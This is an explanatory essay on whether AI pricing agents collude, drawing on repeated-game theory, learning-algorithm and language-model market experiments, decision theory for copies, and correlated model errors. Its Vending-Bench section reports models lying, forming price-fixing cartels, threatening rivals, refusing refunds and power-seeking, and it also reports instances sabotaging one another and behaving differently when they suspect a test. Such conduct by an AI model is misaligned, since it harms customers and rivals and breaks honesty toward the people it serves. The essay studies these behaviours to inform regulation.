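The cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid, had trouble with noisy prices. It first set a target price and watched whether the market kept to it. When the price fell, the members blamed one another, because a low price doesn't reveal who overproduced, which in this case was the American company ADM. The members then had their trade association collect each company's total output every month, which gave them a separate figure for each company. A company that sold more than its allotment had to buy lysine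 from those that had sold less.

*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, also offers some experimental support. People in a laboratory played a repeated Cournot game with noisy prices, and the experiment varied how long they had to wait before changing output. With noisy prices, being able to react quickly did not make collusion easier, though it ordinarily should.

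### When one cheat disappears in the crowd

Noise makes collusion harder to sustain as the group grows. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, start from a paradox. In a model with a million agents who see everything, each agent matters because all the others can react to what it does, but no single agent matters in a model with infinitely many agents. The paradox disappears if the agents observe each other with some noise and the total noise doesn't shrink too quickly as their number grows.

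Sabourian (1990), in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes*, proved a related result for games in which players see only a random signal of how many players chose each action. Under some further assumptions, every credible equilibrium of the repeated game is close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. As in Green's result for firms, the threat of punishment can't deter a player whose cheating nobody would notice.

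An example in *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows how little noise it takes to stop a large group from colluding. In the example, an alarm rings whenever anyone in the group cheats. If nobody ever makes a mistake, the alarm can sustain collusion in a group of any size, because each member knows that its own cheating would set it off.

The sellers' truce in the computing market is an alarm of this kind, since one low price ends it for good. If each of the 3,651 daily sellers accidentally posts a low price one day in a thousand, the truce has a 97 percent chance of ending on its first day. The sellers could be more tolerant and start a price war only when more than ten low prices appear on the same day. But then a deliberate cheat affects whether a price war starts only if exactly ten other sellers have slipped that day, which happens about one day in 330, so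 the threat hardly deters cheating.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general limit for players whose actions are subject to separate random errors of this sort. They use a measure from information theory called *channel capacity*, *C*, which here is the most that the signals in one round can reveal about what the individual players did. Take any Nash equilibrium among *N* players, and ask how much the average player could gain in a round by switching to whatever is best for it in that round alone. The answer is at most

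constant × √( δ/(1 − δ) × *C*/*N* ).

When this is small, the players already act almost as they would in a single round, so there is no room for collusion.

The limit depends on patience and the amount of information per player. If everyone watches a single market price, *C* stays about the same as the group grows, and 1/(1 − δ) has to grow at least in proportion to the number of players. If there is a separate record of each player, as with seller ratings on eBay, *C* grows with *N* and group size no longer matters. The records needn't be complete. Random audits that reveal a fraction of the players' actions each round do nearly as well as any other scheme with the same amount of information.

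The form of punishment matters just as much. A price war hurts everyone, including the sellers who kept to the high price. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in a large group, schemes that reward or punish all players together fail unless 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, is exponentially large in the number of players, even if everyone can see exactly what everyone else did. So large groups need penalties aimed at the member who cheated.

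Their example of a large group that sustains collusion is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-backed cartel. Its more than 7,000 members make over 90 percent of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors each producer's sales, and it can impound the syrup of those who break the rules, fine them, and eventually seize their farms. The maple syrup market isn't fast, so the speed of trading can't explain why such a large cartel holds together.

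In separate work, Sugaya and Wolitzky consider groups in which each player has some chance of being a "bad apple" that always takes the selfish action. If the players are also anonymous and interchangeable, cooperation becomes impossible in a large population. This could protect the customers of AI sellers, since in a market of thousands, a few owners will probably have set their agents to always undercut everyone else.

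### New sellers and the choice of a plan

A high price also attracts new sellers, who take a share of the profits. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the prospect of entry can make cheating more tempting too. If the sellers expect entry to end the high price soon anyway, they have less to lose from a price war.

If sellers change prices monthly and there is a 1 in 12 chance each month that entry permanently eliminates the collusive profits, the largest group that can collude falls from 121 sellers to 11. If they change prices daily and the chance is 1 in 365 each day, it falls from 3,651 to 331.

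*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case from the French mobile phone market. Three operators had avoided offering low-cost plans, which would have drawn customers away from their more expensive ones. When a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched low-cost brands. The paper suggests making entry easier as one remedy against collusion among AI agents.

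Copying an agent is cheap, so entry should be easy in markets where the agent does most of the work, such as translation or bookkeeping. Entry will be slower where a seller also needs a data centre. Entry also does less to stop collusion in a growing market. According to *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984), the folk theorem can still hold as the number of Cournot sellers keeps growing, but only if demand grows as fast.

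Even sellers who could sustain a high price have to settle on one. The folk theorem allows any price between 10 and 55 and many ways to divide the market, and sellers with different costs will prefer different arrangements. Ivaldi and colleagues think that agreement gets harder as the group grows, especially without communication, though they admit that economists have written little about this. Green and Porter thought firms would probably need an explicit agreement to set up their trigger-price scheme because it is complicated. AI agents that share a model may have less trouble coordinating if they tend to pick the same plan independently.

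### Numbers or observability

Whether fast machine traders can sustain collusion probably depends more on what they can observe than on how many of them there are. If each trader can see what the others do, speed raises the maximum number that can collude so high that few markets would ever reach it. If they see only a noisy total of everyone's actions, even two traders may be unable to sustain collusion.

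So the design of a trading platform could matter more than the number of agents on it. A public log that names the agent behind every transaction would give colluding agents the separate records that the lysine cartel had to collect through its trade association. Auditors need those records too, but the traders don't have to see them. Idowu and colleagues cite a European case in which regulators got container shipping companies to stop announcing intended prices, because the announcements let the companies signal future increases to one another.

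Penalties aimed at one agent also work only if the others can recognize it later. Idowu and colleagues worry that a developer could escape a regulator's sanctions by slightly altering a model and releasing it under a new name. An agent could escape a cartel's punishment the same way. A platform that gives every agent a permanent, public identity makes it easier to hold agents responsible, but it also helps them enforce a high price among themselves.

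Hiding the log from the sellers may not be enough to prevent collusion if they all buy pricing advice from a company that can read it. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their limit on cooperation is the same when only a mediator sees the signals and privately recommends an action to each player. A regulator therefore has to check who advises the sellers as well as what the sellers can see.

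## What pricing experiments with AI agents show

The theory of repeated games limits how many sellers could hold a high price, but it doesn't show whether real sellers would reach one. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran laboratory markets with two to five human sellers, who chose quantities as in Cournot's model. Some pairs colluded, but there was little collusion in markets with four or more sellers. Four is far below the 3,651 daily sellers that the theory would allow if patience were the only limit.

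AI sellers may keep prices high by punishing any seller that cuts its price, as in the sellers' truce. They may also never have learned that a cut would raise their profit, or the model they run on may tend to pick high prices and stay there. One way to tell is to make one seller cut its price and watch the others. If they cut too and later raise their prices again, they are punishing the cut. If they do nothing and the seller that cut keeps its extra profit, something else was keeping prices high. This matters to a regulator because hiding rivals' prices from the sellers makes punishment harder but doesn't change a model's tendency to pick high prices.

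### Programs that learn by trial and error

Most of the experiments use a market that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello described in 2020. In every round, the sellers post prices at the same time, and each unit costs 1 to supply. The products differ slightly, so a cheaper rival takes many but not all of a seller's customers, and even competing sellers charge more than cost. With two sellers, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) is 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes their joint profit, is 1.93.

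Calvano and colleagues had two *Q-learning* programs set prices in this market. Such a program keeps a table of estimates of how much each price will eventually earn, given the previous round's prices. It usually picks the price with the best estimate, occasionally tries a random one, and updates the table using the profit it earned. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, recounts that they also learned to punish price cuts and then return to the high price.

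Other economists doubt that high prices among such programs always mean this. Abada and Lambin, among others, found that prices can stay high because the programs explore too little to discover that a lower price would earn more. Asker and colleagues found that the result can depend on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have earned at other prices.

Trading programs can collude with or without threats of punishment. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated Q-learning speculators that know more than the rest of the market about an asset's value. As a group, they earn most if they all trade cautiously, because heavy trading reveals their information. When prices were clear enough to expose a speculator that traded aggressively, the programs learned to punish it. When prices were noisy, the programs stopped trading aggressively after some unlucky results. Sannikov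 and Skrzypacz proved that noise can make collusion by threat impossible, but in these simulations it helped produce the same outcome without any threat.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer work by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The manipulation would harm other investors rather than customers, and it could push prices away from what the assets are worth.

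Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the increase came from how the programs interacted. The finding doesn't show whether they were punishing price cuts, because two programs that both tended to set high prices would produce the same pattern.

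Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer then replaced the learning programs in the two-seller market with agents running GPT-4, a language model. They told the agents to maximize long-run profit and gave them recent results and their own notes from earlier rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds, though nobody had mentioned coordination. Small changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose.

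The agents' notes often showed a worry about price wars. An agent with that worry may hold back from cutting its price even if its rival would never have retaliated, so a threat can work without anyone making it. (Notes like these are weak evidence, since the reasons a model gives need not be what produced its choice.)

### Two to five copies of one model

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers. Each seller ran a copy of the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with instructions to use a discount factor of 0.95. The sellers saw one another's past prices but not the demand formula. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lowest for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds at most. There were ten runs for each number of sellers.

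The last column of the table shows how far the price had moved from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1). Both levels depend on the number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Position between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.3 |

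Keppo and colleagues report price increases of 22, 36, 11 and 3 percent for two, three, four and five sellers, but they measure all of them against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers join. Measured against the competitive price for each number of sellers, the increases are 22, 46, 23 and 15 percent. Collusion still weakens with more than three sellers. Four sellers took an average of 542 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two, and five didn't settle in any run. But the five sellers weren't competing very hard. Their reported price of 1.51 is the lowest in the final round, so their average price was at least that high.

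The three sellers charged 2.00, the price a single owner of all three would have charged. This may be partly coincidence, since a language model might well pick such a round number anyway.

Some of the other results fit the idea that sellers avoid cutting prices because they expect a response. Two sellers told to care only about the current round charged 1.47, the competitive price, and a patient seller paired with one of these averaged 1.62. When two patient sellers competed but only one could see the other's past prices, the average was 1.58. In one such run, the seller without the data stayed at 1.60 whatever happened, and its rival worked this out and settled at 1.55. This is roughly what the theory of monitoring predicts, because a seller can't punish a price cut it can't see.

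The same experiments with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, gave results that are harder to explain as careful calculation. Two patient sellers settled at 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At that price each earns about 0.24 a round, hardly more than the 0.22 it would earn under competition, while the monopoly price would bring in 0.34. Two short-sighted sellers charged 1.05, which left them almost no profit. When the instructions told the patient sellers to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04. A sentence in the prompt could more than halve the price, and neither price made much sense for the seller. The model's reading of its instructions seems to explain these prices better than a threat that the sellers had worked out for themselves.

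### Four sellers from four companies

All of those language-model sellers competed against copies of themselves or closely related models. Lee mixed models from different companies in the same kind of market with four sellers, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. These were each company's cheapest models, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The sellers couldn't communicate, but each saw all four prices for the last twenty rounds, its own sales and profits, and a short note it had written to itself.

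There were eleven combinations of models, with twenty runs of 200 rounds for each. Lee measured collusion over the last fifty rounds with an index based on profit:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit measure is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit, about 0.08 each per round, and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit of 0.20. The competitive price with four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

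| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 |
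| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Four people rarely manage to collude, but four Claude sellers earned well above competitive profits in all twenty runs. They usually agreed on a price within fifteen rounds and kept to it. So the human benchmark doesn't hold for at least some AI sellers.

The low index for four GPT sellers is misleading. In fourteen of the twenty runs, their prices never settled and drifted to around 3, so high that many customers stopped buying. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stuck at exactly 3.00, where each seller made less than half of what it would have made by competing. Buyers in the all-GPT and all-Gemini markets were on average worse off than under a profit-maximizing cartel, but an overseer who looked only for high profits would have missed the GPT markets.

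Mixing the models had no consistent effect. The average index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were in the market mattered more. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices fell quickly over the first thirty rounds, and then Gemini and Claude nearly stopped changing theirs. Since Gemini started highest, markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher price. DeepSeek sellers earned far more alongside Gemini than alongside other DeepSeek sellers.

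Prices in the market with one seller from each company came out close to competitive, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. This is the best evidence in Lee's experiment that diversity protects buyers, but it isn't strong. After correction for the number of comparisons, the effect is statistically significant on one test but not on another. The market also included a GPT seller, and GPT sellers kept prices moving wherever they appeared. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. A market of one Gemini, one Claude and two DeepSeek sellers would help separate the effect of diversity from the effect of GPT.

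The seller that raised the price gained less than a rival. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that six-cent difference shifted much of the profit to DeepSeek. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek did best, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, though Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek in the market with one of each model. Lee points out that a regulator who looks for the firm that led prices up will find one that gained little, while the firm that gained most may never have raised its price.

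Punishment explains little of the high prices. After the thirtieth round, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and a Claude seller only 18 percent. Hardly any seller in the settled markets tried undercutting, even though a seller that dropped to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would have earned 0.34 a round instead of 0.20. The high prices seem to come from the price each model starts at and when it stops adjusting, which is partly a disposition and partly a failure to learn. Lee's figures include undercuts of a single cent, however, so a deep cut might have provoked a stronger response.

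### What kind of diversity breaks collusion

Other experiments also give little support to the idea that any mixture of models will prevent collusion. Lee describes work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of AI sellers chose how much to sell. Pairs that used models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs that used models from the same company.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied markets in which buyers and sellers both make offers. Sellers running GPT-4.1 coordinated more than sellers running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a group with both kinds of seller earned the highest total profit. Prices in the mixed market ended just below the competitive level, so the extra profit may have come from completing more trades rather than charging more.

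Keppo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of difference between agents, one of which was model size. When they paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, the price was almost as high as with two large models but took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

In another experiment, the language model competed against a Q-learning program. The program had first been trained against another Q-learning program until its choices stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, equivalent to 274 years of daily prices. Prices between the language model and the program never settled. The language model tried to keep its price stable, but the program changed its own price erratically without responding, and the language model cut its price to keep up. The final price was 1.51 when the program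 had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still learning.

The sellers that broke collusion all kept changing their prices and didn't respond to a rival's attempts at stability. Diversity alone may not help buyers, since two models from different companies may both settle at 2.00. A seller that disrupts collusion also isn't necessarily competing. The GPT sellers in Lee's markets disrupted it, but four of them together charged more than a cartel would.

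### Sellers that can write to each other

Real companies would probably let their agents send messages, which makes collusion easier to start. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents, each aiming to maximize its own profit and facing a wholesale cost of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

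Anthropic treats the matching prices as collusion and attributes them to the agents being similar and so tending to make the same choice in the same situation. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, though, because identical sellers who compete fiercely also end up at the same price. It would help to know how far above 10 the agents' price was, and what the others did when one agent charged less.

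*Vending-Bench Arena*, by the company Andon Labs, is a longer and more complex test. Each model has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine, competing with rivals' machines at the same location. The agents deal with suppliers and can email one another. According to the website Claude World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel early in 2026 and recruited all three of its competitors.

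Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds, and its training seems to have contributed to this behaviour. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that Anthropic blamed two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. Anderson adds that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8.

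Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 no longer showed deception or power-seeking but still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one case, it accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent.

The later models didn't follow a steady trend either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Claude Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always declined. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the gap.

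Claude Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The three models played four games against each other without colluding. The number of sellers hardly changed between these tests, so most of the difference probably comes from the models' dispositions, which developers can evidently change in either direction within months.

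Punishment plays a larger role here than in Lee's markets. Opus 4.8 often threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed price, and told one rival that the rival would run out of money first. The agreements needed some threat of this kind. In a game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the others agreed and Sol immediately dropped its own price to $2.14. This is a clear example of the temptation to undercut described in the theory of repeated games.

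The results may not carry over to real shops, because the models often recognize that they are in a simulation. Opus 4.8 once went ahead with a price agreement after reasoning that the simulation allowed it, and on another occasion declined one as risky and "probably against the rules". Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered it as "market stabilization". Models could collude less than they would in a real shop because they suspect a test, or more because they think no real customer will pay. The cartel counts are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often any of them would collude in practice.

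### Markets with more than eight sellers

None of these experiments had more than eight AI sellers. Most of the evidence on the effect of adding sellers comes from Keppo and colleagues, who used copies of one model and stopped at five sellers. Lee always used four, and Anthropic doesn't separate its results for games with three sellers from those with eight. So these experiments don't test the claim that agents in a large market stop being strategic.

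Computing time is one obstacle to larger experiments. A full run of 1,000 rounds took Keppo and colleagues two to three days, and the three settings with more than two sellers took nearly 1,200 hours in all. But in Lee's experiments with cheap models, most of the markets without GPT settled within 200 rounds, so larger experiments should be feasible.

Extrapolating from the theory instead would be risky, because its limits on the number of colluding sellers assume that each one could gain by cheating but holds back because the others would respond. If prices are high because a model starts at 2.50, lowers its price a little and then stops, adding more copies of it might not lower prices at all. However, the gain from cheating does grow with the number of sellers. In Lee's market, cutting the price from the monopoly level to 1.50 multiplies a seller's profit by 1.7 when there are four sellers,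 and would multiply it by about four if there were a hundred, all starting from the same price. A model that doesn't cut its price for the smaller gain might do so for the larger one.

The effect of a persistent undercutter in a large market depends on how much of the market it can serve and whether the other sellers lower their prices too. An experiment could test this with a hundred copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent colluder in Lee's single-model markets. If the price stayed near 2, the experimenters could replace the copies one at a time with sellers that always undercut, and count how many it took to bring the price down.

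## When many copies act as one agent

A hundred sellers that all run Claude Haiku 4.5 might act as a hundred competitors or as a single seller. In a Cournot model of a market for computing time, the price is 10.9 if they decide separately and 55 if they decide as one.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), an article about legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances (running copies) of Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This is hard because nobody can read beliefs and desires off a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces. The right count also depends on its purpose. A court deciding who should pay for damage needs to tie each action to a person or company, so it might treat seventeen instances run by one company as one. *How to Count AIs* argues that anyone who wants to govern the behaviour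 of the AIs themselves has to know which units have stable and coherent goals.

Philosophers have considered other units too. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a list of six, including the weights, the instance, the collective and the character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes seriously the view that one conversation can contain two minds if the model's persona changes partway through. For comparing many agents with one, it is more useful to ask whether the copies share weights, goals, information or choices.

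### Two instances at rival firms

If two rival insurers each use an instance of the same model to price flood cover in one town, the instances won't necessarily cooperate just because they have the same weights. When Anthropic gave three instances of one model conflicting versions of a programming task, they sabotaged one another. Conversely, agents with different weights can act as one if a single company directs them all.

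The insurers' goals are opposed, since each wants the other's customers. Whether the instances' goals are opposed depends on how much those goals come from instructions and how much from training. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested whether 13 leading models would stay loyal to their own principal when another party tried to persuade them otherwise. Nine mostly refused the other party and still did what their principal asked. Three did badly, but mainly because they refused their own principal's legitimate requests. Ordinary instructions therefore seem to determine whom most of today's models work for. But if training had given the model some further goal of its own, both instances would share it, and the two insurers would be using the same agent without knowing it.

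The instances have some information in common, such as public flood maps, but each sees only its own insurer's claims records. Giving them all the same information wouldn't make them act as one agent, just as two chess players are still opponents even though both see the whole board.

Two instances of the same model may make similar choices even if their goals are opposed. For example, two instances pricing flood insurance for competing insurers read the same maps and reason about them in the same way, so they may well quote the same premium for the same house without any agreement. A homeowner who gets both quotes learns little more than from one, and if the model underestimates the risk, both insurers will run short of money in the same flood.

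### One decision made twice

Game theorists usually assume that players choose independently, which is doubtful for exact copies. In a single season of the example with two fishing firms, each firm gets 2 if both agents hold back and 1 if both fish hard. If only one agent fishes hard, its firm gets 3 and the other gets 0. This time the agents are exact copies with the same instructions and information.

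The philosopher David Lewis held in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that a player should defect however similar the other player is, and however certain both are that they will choose alike. One agent's choice has no effect on the other's, and fishing hard brings in 1 more whatever the other does. This conclusion follows from *causal decision theory*, the view that agents should judge an action only by what it causes.

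Hofstadter (1985) reached the opposite answer in *Metamagical Themas*. If reasoning alone determines the choice, two players who reason equally well in the same situation must choose alike. One player can't get 3 while the other gets 0, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each, and a player who sees this will hold back. Hofstadter called this *superrationality*. He compared it to two schoolchildren in different states who both divide 507 by 13 and get 39, though neither influences the other.

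In 1983 Hofstadter tried the prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends, each playing one round against all the others. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Even some of the cooperators weren't superrational: one had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to appear in print as a defector. Hofstadter's friends were only roughly alike, so their choices are weak evidence of what exact copies should do.

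*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a more general argument for cooperation. An agent that follows this theory asks which choice would be best if every instance of its decision procedure made the same one. It cooperates with a copy of itself, but *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that it defects against an opponent that decides in an unrelated way. Evidential decision theory also favours cooperating with a copy, because it treats the agent's choice as evidence of what the copy will do.

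Evidential reasoning also applies to players who are merely similar. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Holding back then earns 2*p* on average, and fishing hard earns *p* + 3(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above ¾. If cooperation is valuable enough, even slight similarity is enough. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays a million dollars and defecting adds only a thousand, the threshold is just 0.5005.

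Experiments can show which theory AI models tend to follow, though not which theory is rational. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar their partner in a prisoner's dilemma was to them, from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent, switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. Their written reasoning mostly appealed to their own payoff rather than to the common good.

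Of the other three models, GPT-4o chose more or less at random and GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time with a partner described as 80 percent similar, but never with one described as identical. Superrationality is therefore unlikely to explain the high prices that four Haiku sellers kept up in Lee's markets.

Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, so a company might get rival firms' agents to cooperate just by telling them that they are alike. A shared name may not be enough, however. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that a group label alone had little effect when an agent had to give something up to favour its group. Agents favoured their group when they had seen its members favour one another.

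If the hundred sellers in Cournot's market were exact copies and superrational, each would offer 0.45 hours instead of 0.89. The price would be 55, and each would earn about 20 instead of 0.79. They could do this in a single round, without threatening a price war or seeing one another's sales. Impatience and noise, which hinder ordinary collusion, would therefore no longer protect customers.

Near-copies are less of a threat in large groups. Kundu and colleagues analyse agents that each expect any other agent to copy a change of strategy with probability *b*. In equilibrium, each agent's payoff falls short of the best they could get by all acting alike by at most

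*R*(1 − *b*^(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of agents and *R* is the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the game. If *b* is 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5 percent of *R* for two agents, but it could be 37 percent for ten and over 99 percent for a hundred. The models they tested also found it much harder to cooperate when there were more than two players.

Experiments with real copies have had mixed results. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, the agents could talk to one another and all settled on the same strategy, but then defected simultaneously and lowered their own rewards. *More than Independent* (2026) found that copies forbidden to share answers colluded more in larger groups, at an average rate of 17 percent in pairs and 56 percent in groups of 128. Mixed groups colluded less.

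### Agents that read each other's code

Superrational agents have to trust that they are alike, but agents that can read each other's code can check. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it acts. Suppose both fishing firms submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and fishes hard otherwise.

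Both hold back and each firm earns 2. A firm that submits anything else faces an opponent that fishes hard, so it earns at most 1. Neither firm can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because a firm's choice of program causally affects what the other program does.

Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can sustain, in a single round, the same wide range of outcomes that patient players can sustain in a repeated game under the folk theorem.

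Cooperation requires that each program can read the other's real code and that the owners cannot swap the code afterwards. The owners must also submit exactly the same text, since a single extra space would prevent cooperation.

Later work removed the need for identical text. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two such programs can cooperate even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, because of a theorem in logic by Martin Löb. It states that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and both programs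 cooperate if they search for long enough.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler method. A program cooperates outright with some small probability, say one in ten, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that averages ten steps. The chain ends when one of them cooperates outright, and all the others then copy that choice.

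No one can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave, and a company is unlikely to show a rival its agent's instructions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, therefore studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency generally led to more cooperation. They also proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In that case, the fishing agents would both fish hard. Testing the other program beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because the program can cooperate on every test and defect in the real game.

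The two insurers' instances are in this position. Each may know the other runs on the same weights, but either insurer could have added a secret line telling its agent to undercut the other. The possibility of secret instructions therefore gives customers some protection. A marketplace that published every agent's full configuration, perhaps to make the agents accountable, would remove that protection. Yudkowsky's prediction that twenty superintelligences would strike a bargain by reasoning about each other's code also assumes they can see the code that actually runs.

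### A thousand agents worth ten

Agents that never cooperate can still make the same mistakes. Suppose *N* agents each estimate next year's flood losses, and each estimate has an error with variance *v*. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error with variance *v*/*N*. If every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the variance is

*v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*.

So the average is only as reliable as one from this many independent agents:

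*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

If the correlation *ρ* between agents is 0.1, a thousand agents average out risk about as well as ten independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the group can never average out risk better than 1/*ρ* independent agents would.

| Correlation between errors | Ten agents are worth | A thousand agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
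| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Correlations between real models' errors can be far above 0.1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which instances of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, and a market of forty instances was no more accurate than a single one. Across four small models from different makers, the correlation averaged 0.68 between instances of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

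Training on people's preferences seems to be part of the cause. In one model, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving ten instances different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44, which was nearly as effective as adding a second model.

Other studies also find that models from different companies make similar errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent judges would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

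These numbers probably overstate how much the models have in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree often just because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. The problem is worse with forecasts, because two forecasters who both put the chance of rain at 50 percent will always have the same error, even if they learned from entirely different sources. But question difficulty can't explain the whole pattern, because Begin and colleagues found a much higher correlation within models than between them.

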